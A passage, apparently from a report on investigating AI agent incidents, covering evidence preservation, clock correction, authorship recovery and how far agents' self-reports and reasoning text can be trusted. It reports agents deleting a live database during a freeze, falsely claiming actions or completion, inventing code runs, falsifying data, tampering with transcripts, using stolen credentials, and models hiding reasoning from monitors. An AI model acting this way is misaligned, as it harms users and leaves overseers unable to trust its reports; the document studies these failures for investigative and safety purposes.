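Investigators also have to allow for the agent handling the same request in different ways. When the researchers repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so a missing scheduled job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the choice of tools and anything the model generated could differ.

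OpenClaw does not save the exact input it assembles for each model call, so investigators have to approximate it. When the agent reads or edits a file, the transcript records the content, which lets investigators partly reconstruct what the file contained at the time. The study covered one version of fast-changing software on one operating system, and left out memory and network traffic. Anyone investigating a later version should first check whether the file locations and the 24-hour limit still apply.

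### When one party holds the only copy

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, shows why more than one party should hold copies of the evidence. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

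Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) is openly hostile to Tesla but bases its chronology on the trial transcripts:

- **April 2019:** Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and driving data, received confirmation and deleted its own copy.
- **May 2019:** A police investigator asked Tesla for the crash data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer said he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to write in his request. Tesla sent call logs and the owner's manual, but not the crash file.
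- **June 2019:** The investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer that day, but a forensic examination found that someone had.
- **Late 2024 to early 2025:** The court let outside experts copy the computer's memory chip bit for bit. In the copy, the plaintiffs' expert found the crash file's name, its hash and its location on Tesla's server.
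- **May 2025:** Tesla, which had told the plaintiffs that the file did not exist, produced it along with the server's access logs.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, also report that Tesla later said in court it had the data all along. Recovering the data depended on handling the chip carefully. According to TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*, a hacker who helped the plaintiffs warned them not to simply switch the computers on, and worked from a forensic copy. The car had marked the data for deletion but had not yet overwritten it.

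The court's order, issued after the evidence was recovered, records that both sides agreed that Autopilot disengaged about 1.65 seconds before impact. They still disagreed on whether McGee had disabled automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and awarded $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions of deleted data when discussing the punitive award. But Tesla (2025) wrote in its motion to overturn the verdict that the judge had found no sufficient link between its handling of data after the crash and the injuries. If so, the punitive damages were not legally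 a penalty for withholding evidence, though the evidence about Tesla's data handling may still have influenced the jurors. Tesla also argued that the jury should never have heard that evidence. The judge rejected the motion in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The verdict is not final, because Tesla has asked an appeals court to vacate it, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

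An agent's vendor could create the same problem with an ordinary harness that uploads each transcript and deletes the local copy to save space. The deployer should keep its own copy at least until someone with no stake in the dispute holds another. If the parties won't exchange the records, they can at least exchange hashes of them on the first day. Investigators should also word their own requests. A request for every file received from a machine in a given period, with the access logs for those files, leaves the holder less room to choose what to hand over than a request for "the crash data".

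### Putting the entries in order

Pustozerova and colleagues list delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting on agents. The METR and Redwood researchers had to estimate times for actions with no recorded time. More often, every entry has a time but the clocks disagree. The investigator should keep each original time and add a corrected one beside it, given as a range because the correction is an estimate.

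In an invented case, a customer has received the same refund twice. The investigator has three records:

- The payment service's log shows that it accepted refunds at 10:00:03.1 and 10:00:07.9. Its clock is the reference.
- The agent's transcript shows one refund request, at 10:00:04.9.
- A summary that an AI model generated later reads: "The payment service processed the refund twice."

According to the recorded times, the agent asked for the refund 1.8 seconds after the service accepted it. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so if this request led to the first refund, at least one clock is wrong.

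#### Correcting the clock

The same rule makes it possible to measure the error. The investigator looks for another exchange that both machines recorded, and finds a status query from a minute earlier:

| Event | Agent's clock | Service's clock |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine sends the query | 09:59:02.0 | – |
| The service receives it and replies at once | – | 09:59:00.3 |
| The agent's machine receives the reply | 09:59:02.6 | – |

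The agent's clock read 02.0 when the query left and 02.6 when the reply arrived. The service's clock read 00.3 at some point in between, so the agent's clock was at least 1.7 seconds and at most 2.3 seconds ahead of the service's. That puts the offset at 2.0 seconds, give or take 0.3. The margin of error is half the 0.6-second round trip, so a faster exchange would give a more precise estimate.

The exchange should take place close in time to the incident. An ordinary computer clock can gain or lose a few seconds a day if left uncorrected, and it can jump when software corrects it. The drift over one minute is negligible.

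#### Narrowing the range

| Information used | When the request left the agent's machine |
|---|---|
| The transcript's time, corrected for the clock | 10:00:02.6 to 10:00:03.2 |
| The request left before the service accepted it at 03.1 | 10:00:02.6 to 10:00:03.1 |
| An automatic retry left 5 seconds later, before 07.9 | 10:00:02.6 to 10:00:02.9 |

The last step relies on the agent's payment tool being set to resend a request if no reply arrives within 5 seconds. If the original request had left after 02.9, the retry would have left after 07.9, too late to cause the second refund.

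Each narrower range depends on an extra assumption. The limit of 03.1 holds only if this request led to the first refund, and the limit of 02.9 holds only if there was a retry. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether there was a retry can't use the 02.9 limit as evidence of one.

#### A retry or a second agent

A retry would explain why the transcript shows only one request, since the harness recorded the model's tool call and the tool resent it without notifying the harness. The timing also fits, because the service accepted the refunds 4.8 seconds apart and the retry would have to have taken only 0.2 seconds less than the original request to be accepted, which is unremarkable.

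But the agent shares its credential with a second agent, which may have refunded the same customer in a request recorded in a different transcript. If that request was equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following minute, the chance of a gap between 4.7 and 5.3 seconds would be only 1%. This favours a retry, though less strongly if both agents were responding to the same complaint, because their requests would then tend to arrive close together.

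The service may also have received one request and processed it twice, as described in the generated summary. The summary is not evidence for this, because the model generated it from a transcript that leaves out retries. Anyone who saw one request and two refunds in that transcript would probably also conclude that the service was at fault.

If the transcript gives the time of the reply, the investigator can make one check without correcting any clock, because both times come from the same machine and the offset cancels out. A reply before 10:00:09.9 on the agent's clock would mean the tool had not waited 5 seconds, which would rule out a retry. A later reply would fit a retry but wouldn't prove one.

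The request log at the service's gateway, where requests enter its network, would settle the question. It should show each request's source and an identifier that the tool creates once per instruction and repeats on every retry.

| Gateway log | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Two requests from the agent's machine, with the same identifier | A retry |
| Two requests with different identifiers, one from the second agent | A second agent |
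| One request | The service processed it twice |

A retry would not necessarily clear the service of blame, because payment services commonly use such identifiers to avoid paying twice.

#### Ordering events without clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order events without measuring time. Each program keeps a counter, adds one at every event, and attaches its value to every message it sends. A program that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its current value and the one in the message. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect. But a lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, because unrelated events also have numbers.

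Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each program keeps a list with one counter for every program in the system and adds one to its own counter at each event. Each message carries the sender's list, and the receiver takes the larger of the two values for each program before adding one to its own counter. One event came before another if none of the counters in its list is higher and at least one is lower. If each list has a counter that is higher than in the other, neither event could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

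The lists below give the counters for the agent's tool, the second agent and the service, in that order.

| Event | Lamport, retry | Lamport, second agent | Vector, retry | Vector, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request leaves | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| The service accepts it | 2 | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Another request leaves | 2 | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| The service accepts that one | 3 | 3 | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |

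Lamport's counters can't distinguish the two explanations, because the service's log contains 2 and 3 either way. If the system uses vector clocks instead, the log's last entry shows whether the tool or the second agent sent the other request.

Vector clocks become unwieldy in large systems, since 1,200 agents would need 1,200 counters on every message. They also miss influence through channels that don't carry the counters. Lamport's example was a telephone call between two users, and the July agents' message board would have been another such channel. Even without counters, an investigator can apply the underlying rule to ordinary records, because a trace shows which operation started which.

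### What financial markets did about their clocks

Financial regulators limited clock error by law after a crash that took them months to reconstruct. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings on 30 September. No single record tracked orders across all the exchanges and brokers, so their staff had to combine data from many sources.

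Nanex, a market data company, argued that some delayed New York Stock Exchange quotes were stamped with the time they left a queue, which hid the delay. If that is right, more accurate clocks would not have helped, because the software read the clock at the wrong moment. The official 2010 report was also incomplete. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom US prosecutors accused in 2015 of contributing to the crash with large orders he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

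In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, one database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. Brokers have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. The limit for orders that people enter by hand is one second. Brokers started reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash. By then the exchanges had replaced their first contractor. SEC staff used the data in their 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares.

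The database's original budget for 2025 was nearly $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the cost. Earlier that year the SEC had allowed brokers to stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, out of concern for privacy and security. At the end of 2025 the database was still running, and the SEC was reviewing its scope and cost.

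The European Union regulates clocks but has not built such a database of orders. Since January 2018, its fastest trading venues and high-frequency traders have had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC. The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. A 2024 amendment extended the requirement to more firms, including some that publish market data.

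These limits determine which disputes timestamps can settle. If two brokers' clocks are each allowed an error of 50 milliseconds, they can differ by 100, so their times alone can't show which of two events came first if the events were less than 100 milliseconds apart. With an allowed error of 100 microseconds, that gap shrinks to 200 microseconds. A 50-millisecond rule would have cut the initial range in the refund case from 0.6 seconds to 0.1. Deployers of agents could adopt such a rule cheaply, because standard software already keeps the clocks on most well-run servers that accurate. The US experience is a stronger warning about the cost and delay of a central database.

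### Recovering authorship without identity data

Accurate clocks can't show which of two agents used a shared credential. If the systems that carried an agent's output removed the agent's name, an investigator may have only the text. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover authorship from the text alone. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later test each stretch of text for each agent's pattern and look for where one pattern changes to another.

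The experiment used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, the method scored only 21.5 to 24.5% for naming the right agent, while the comparison methods scored 0 to 4.2%.

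The results of the harder test are difficult to interpret. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so if the score simply counted correct guesses, 21.5 to 24.5% would be about what chance would produce. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests a stricter measure. Either way, a result with a score that low could at most suggest where to look, and would not be enough to support an accusation.

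The method also works only if someone embedded the patterns before the incident, and a deployer that uses another company's model would probably need that company's help. It identifies which agent generated a passage, but doesn't show who acted on it or which agents communicated. It would be of little use in the refund case, because a refund request contains a few fixed fields and an amount, and too little freely chosen text to carry a pattern.

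### Ranking the sources and marking what stays contradictory

An investigator with conflicting records has to decide how much weight to give each one. One test is whether the records are independent, meaning that no single error could have made them wrong in the same way. Another is closeness, or how few steps separate a record from the effect in dispute. In the refund case, that effect is the money the customer received.

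| Source | Origin of its information | Closeness to the refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank statement | The bank's own accounts | Records the money itself |
| Payment service's log | The service's software | Records the decision to pay |
| Payment tool's log, if it exists | Software on the agent's machine | Records requests sent, not their effect |
| Agent's transcript | The harness | Records the model's tool call |
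| Generated summary | The transcript | Records nothing new |

Which record is the best evidence depends on the question. The bank statement is the best evidence of how many refunds the customer received, but it doesn't show what the model requested. The transcript is the best evidence of that. The weight of a record also depends on the parties' interests. The service's operator has a reason to deny a fault, so the service's log is more convincing if it shows two acceptances than if it shows only one.

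The finished timeline should show how well the evidence supports each entry. An entry might be *confirmed* if two independent records agree, *single-source* if only one record supports it, *inferred* if it follows from a calculation, and *disputed* if the evidence supports conflicting accounts. If the customer's bank statement shows two payments, the refund timeline looks like this:

| Time on the service's clock | Event | Status |
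|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02.6 to 10:00:03.2 | The agent's machine sends a refund request | Event single-source, time inferred |
| 10:00:03.1 | The service accepts a refund | Event confirmed, time single-source |
| Before 10:00:07.9 | The agent's tool resends the request, a second agent sends one, or nobody does | Disputed; the gateway log would decide |
| 10:00:07.9 | The service accepts another refund | Event confirmed, time single-source |

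The timeline gives the widest range of times for the agent's request because the narrower ranges depend on explanations that are still in dispute. It doesn't use the generated summary as evidence for any of these events. If the summary belongs on the timeline at all, it belongs at the time the model generated it.

When two records conflict, investigators should keep both entries rather than average the times or drop the less convenient record. They should list the possible explanations and name the record that would decide between them, along with who holds it and when it expires. If the service keeps its gateway log for 30 days, investigators have that long to resolve the refund dispute. For some conflicts, no deciding record exists. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an incident involving both people and agents may have no single true account, and a log can't show what a user meant by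 an ambiguous instruction.

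## Judging what a system says about its own actions

The investigator in the refund case could also ask the agent what happened. The agent can answer in seconds and in plain language, while the other records may belong to companies that take weeks to reply. How useful the answer is depends on whether it describes an action or a reason. If the agent says "I sent one refund request," the investigator can check that against the payment service's gateway log. If it adds "I sent it because the customer complained twice," the investigator can check whether the customer complained twice, but no log records whether the complaints led to the request.

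### How a model produces an account of the past

When someone asks an agent about an earlier action, the harness adds the question to the model's context, and the model generates a likely continuation of that text. The model has no separate record of its earlier computations. If the context still contains the tool call and its result, the model can often describe them correctly, much as a person could after reading the transcript, but it will usually generate an answer even if they are missing.

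Many systems discard the chain of thought from earlier turns, and by the time someone asks about an action, a harness may have replaced old messages with a summary. A new session may start with only the agent's memory files. The provider may also have updated the model, in which case the answer comes from a model that didn't take the action.

The reasons a system gives for its actions are unreliable even when the context is complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people do when they explain addition, instead of the two pathways the researchers had observed.

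Models may have some access to their own internal states. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected anything unusual. At the best settings, the model named the concept about 20% of the time, too rarely for an investigator to rely on its reports.

#### Why the answers vary

The question is part of the text that the model continues, so its wording affects the answer. An investigator in the invented case of the missing file might ask any of these:

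- "Why did you delete budget-old.xlsx?" assumes that the agent deleted the file, and the likeliest continuation is a reason for doing so.
- "Did you delete budget-old.xlsx?" leaves the matter open, but the earlier sentence "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx" is still in the context and makes a yes more likely.
- "List each tool call you issued after 14:00, with its identifier" directs the model to entries that the investigator can look up.

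When Anthropic tested ways of getting truthful answers from models that generate false statements, prompts that simply encouraged honesty were among the most effective.

The same question can also produce different answers, because the software normally picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model would blame the payment service 70% of the time and a second agent 30% of the time. Asking once would produce one confident account with no sign of the alternative. Five separate answers would all agree only about 17% of the time, so repeating the question is an easy way to expose an unstable answer. But a stable answer can still be false, because the same misleading context may lead to the same mistake every time.

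### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin questioned the agent and published its answers.

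| The agent's statement | Type | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It ran commands without permission and deleted the data | Action | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted data from the live database |
| Nobody could restore the data, because it had destroyed every version | State of the system | Lemkin restored it |
| It panicked when queries returned nothing | Reason | None in the press reports |

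Replit's coding agent was right that it had deleted the database but wrong that a rollback would not work, and its tone gave no sign of which answer was correct. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report from The Register, quotes a post by the user, Lemkin: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." It also reports that he asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100. A model will give such a rating when asked, but the rating is not a measurement of anything.

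The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. The guide referred to the development environment, so it was still unclear whether a live database was recoverable, but there was good reason to try. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. If he had accepted its answer, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

The false statement also appeared in the press. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes, although it also reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. An investigator who relied on that article would repeat the agent's error.

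### Reported completion in "Agents of Chaos"

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Agents of Chaos* because they could inspect the systems their agents described. They ran agents on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents, including two called Ash and Jarvis, and tried to make them fail.

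| What the agent reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Ash had reset its email account and deleted a secret | The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website; Ash had removed only its local email setup |
| Jarvis listed six emails when asked for all those from a 12-hour period | When asked to check, it listed 18 |
| Ash had finished setting up a task to monitor files ("Setup Complete!") | It had left two scripts running with no condition for stopping |
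| "The record is gone", after a researcher demanded that Ash delete personal details | Ash had removed names from its memory files, but the conversation was still in its current context |

Each row needs a different check. An investigator can look in the provider's mailbox to determine whether the email exists, and list the running processes to find the scripts. For the deleted record, the investigator first has to establish which record the agent meant. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash accurately explained the difference between stored memory and current context, but only after a second researcher noticed an inconsistency, and by then the explanation sounded like an excuse.

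The account of the deleted secret changed further with time. The day after the incident, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work" and presented the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests from people in authority. In fact, it had wiped its own email setup at the urging of someone who wasn't its owner, and the email had survived. Someone who read only the post would have been misled about the outcome and given a flattering reason for it.

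Pressure can distort self-reports too. When the researcher who had demanded the deletion dismissed each offer as insufficient, Ash made larger concessions and eventually agreed to leave the server. An investigator who keeps pressing an agent to admit fault may get an admission for the same reason.

The study shows that these failures happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities rather than estimate rates. All four cases in the table also involve agents running on one model, Kimi K2.5.

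### Invented actions, from o3 to current models

A system may also report actions it never took. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, documents such reports from an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Transluce's researchers tested the model in conversations where it had no tool for running code. They chatted with it themselves and had another AI model hold many more conversations with it, then searched the transcripts for claims about running code.

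The model often claimed to have run programs, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another conversation, it gave a supposed prime number and falsely claimed to have tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model defended the claim by inventing a copying mistake and said it no longer had the correct number.

Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. One of its suggested explanations is that the software discarded the chain of thought after each turn, so users were asking about reasoning that the model could no longer access. Another is that training rewarded correct answers without checking how the model described its work. Transluce didn't test either explanation, but an investigator can check whether earlier reasoning was still in the context when someone asked about it.

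Later models do better on similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes coding tasks that measure how often a model makes false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks and background work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so neither model's rate applies to ordinary use. An investigator also can't use the ratios to work out how likely a particular report from Astra is to be false.

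*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, also lists large reductions in a model's misleading claims about its own actions.

Follow-up questions are a weak way to uncover a false report. OpenAI's system card describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When Apollo then asked about the work, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo had only three days for testing and cautioned that Astra's low rate was not strong evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

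#### Admissions can be false too

People tend to believe confessions because few people admit to things they haven't done. That assumption doesn't carry over to models. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with a confession of any errors or broken rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results from five tests for hallucination, meaning statements that the model made up:

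| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. (Both figures are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%.) The confessions are a good way to flag possible hallucinations, but an investigator would still have to check each one, and a model without this training may do worse. The method also doesn't help with errors that the model doesn't treat as errors.

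### Reasoning written before the action

A model generates its chain of thought before acting, so unlike an answer to an investigator's question, it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. The chain of thought is also in the model's context when the model generates the tool call, so it may influence what the agent does. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. They list reasoning text among the few records that can provide evidence about every kind of cause in their framework, from training to a misleading web page.

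A model can reach its answer in a way that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the output. They usually can't observe this directly, so they change something and see whether the answer and the reasoning change with it.

#### The main experiments

Two studies from 2023 tested models that are now outdated, but later work still uses their methods. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, they arranged the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). This and similar biases lowered accuracy on 13 sets of tasks by as much as 36%, because the models shifted towards the suggested answer. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported such answers, only one mentioned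 the bias.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, then had the model answer. Removing the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. How much the reasoning text affects the answers therefore depends heavily on the task.

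*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints they use. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where they could earn a high score by cheating. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned cheating less than 2% of the time.

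These tests probably understate how useful reasoning text is for investigating agents, because a model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning. Later in 2025, METR and researchers at Google DeepMind separately found that reasoning text was much more revealing when the task was too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Spending hours breaking into a server is closer to that kind of task than copying an answer from metadata.

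#### What silence is worth

The 25% figure also shows why a mention and an omission should be given different weight. Suppose an investigator thinks a hidden instruction is as likely as not to have influenced an agent. Assume the agent's reasoning mentions the instruction in 25% of cases where it had an influence and 1% of cases where it had none.

| Reasoning text | Chance that the instruction had an influence |
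|---|---|
| Before reading it | 50% |
| It mentions the instruction | 96% |
| It doesn't mention the instruction | 43% |

A mention would make the investigator nearly certain, but the absence of one would barely change their view. The 1% figure is an assumption, and it would be too low for a model that often discusses instructions without following them.

### How far reasoning text can be relied on in 2026

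At the start of the year, the evidence suggested that models had little ability to disguise their reasoning. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study, published on 5 March, that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models mostly failed to comply.

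Six months later, OpenAI reported a different result for Astra. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model could control its reasoning text 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for Sol at the same length of text. It also reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, just telling the model about such a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning, and Astra can do considerably more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. If an agent can do the harmful part of a task that way, its transcript may contain no statement of intent.

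OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Investigators will more often face agents that were not told to hide anything. But Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information in OpenAI's standard tests, so a lack of such information in an Astra transcript is even weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong than it is in an older transcript. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

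The cause of the increase in control is still uncertain. Forkast attributes it to Astra's design, which repeats some internal computation without producing text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain the increase, and is still investigating. Several of the safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

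Tools that examine a model's internal activity may eventually help. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic's tools regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment during prohibited actions even when the written reasoning showed none. Few investigators outside the developer have the access these tools require. Even the reasoning text may be unavailable, as it was for Sol when Apollo compared the two models. Many products show users only a model-generated summary of the reasoning, so an investigator should establish whether a text is the original before quoting it.

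### Evidence of intent or an artifact to explain

Sardianos and colleagues, who designed HANSARD, take a stricter view than Ezell and colleagues by treating self-reports as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". HANSARD's graph therefore never records a self-report as the cause of an action. If an agent writes "I deleted the file because the user asked me to", investigators have to establish the effect of the user's request in some other way.

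Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent may anticipate an investigation and generate a reason that clears it. This is plausible because the agents in the July intrusion acted on the assumption that a scorer would read their transcripts, and some tried to alter the tool records. An agent that can do that can also write misleading reasoning. Training can unintentionally encourage this. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

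The rule is right for statements made after the event, but it seems too strict for the chain of thought. Reasoning text is part of the input the model uses to generate its next action, and Lanham and colleagues showed that changing it can change the result. Where replay is possible, an investigator can remove a sentence from the reasoning and see whether the agent still takes the same action. If the action usually disappears, the sentence contributed to it, whether or not it was an honest description. HANSARD already relies on replay to establish other causes, so it could do the same for reasoning text.

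Ezell and colleagues' position is more practical, because investigators who ignored reasoning text would lose much of what they could learn about motive. The METR and Redwood researchers, for example, drew most of their evidence about the July agents' goals from reasoning text. But they were looking for patterns across many transcripts, where an occasional misleading passage matters less. To establish why one agent took one action, investigators need either a replay or other evidence that fits the stated reason but not competing explanations.

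### Taking a statement and using it

An agent's statement can still save an investigator time. If the agent in the refund case blames a second agent, the investigator knows to request the second agent's transcript before it expires. Most of the investigator's effort goes into questioning the agent without contaminating the evidence, and into not treating its answer as a finding.

1. **Secure the records, then ask early.** Later on, the harness may have shortened the context, or the provider may have replaced the model. The context may also have filled up with accusations and other people's theories, which the model can repeat as its own account.
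2. **Ask in a copy.** A question put to the original session becomes part of its context and can affect what the agent does next. The copy should have no working credentials, in case the agent tries to repair the damage.
3. **Begin with an open question about actions.** "What did you do between 10:00 and 10:05?" is better than "Why did you pay the customer twice?" Questions about reasons should come last, because they are the most likely to suggest an answer.
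4. **Repeat each question in several fresh copies.** The investigator should keep every answer, including the ones that don't fit.
5. **Save the exchange exactly.** This means the precise question, everything else in the model's context, the model version, the settings and the time. Without the question, nobody can tell whether the agent volunteered a claim or echoed it.
6. **Turn each claim into a check.** The timeline should cite the record that confirms or contradicts the claim, not the claim itself.

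In the Replit case, an investigator following the last step would have immediately tried to restore the database. The investigator could even have examined the agent's claim that it panicked. A query log wouldn't record panic, but it would show whether any queries had returned nothing before the deletion. If some had, the investigator could replay the episode with normal results in their place and count how often the agent still deleted the data.

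## Using AI systems to read the records

An investigator can question one agent in an afternoon, but reading the records of a large incident takes far longer. For the July intrusion, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, which is probably an underestimate, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them once. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left most of the reading to AI analysts that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To pay for model access, they used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free.

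By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute. On the same assumption, the AI analysts could read all 1,300 transcripts in under seven minutes. Checking the results took much longer, because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages.

### How METR and Redwood delegated the reading

The researchers ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces short enough for its context window, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read parts of many transcripts themselves, but AI analysts had usually picked out those parts, so this reading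 could expose a false claim but was much less likely to reveal something the analysts had missed.

The analysts made several errors that the researchers did catch, some only after a while:

- One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made an early version of a figure.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A database of messages that the analysts built had about 110,000 entries, although agents had posted only a little over 70,000 messages and files. It probably included many messages that agents had tried and failed to post.
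- The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

Some results also depended heavily on the definition used. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures could be accurate for what they measured, so an investigator who quotes either one should also quote the instruction that produced it.

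Charitable summaries were harder to catch, because each statement in them could be true. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under the harmless-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The AI analyst that described the episode didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analyst review the description, and it suggested the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

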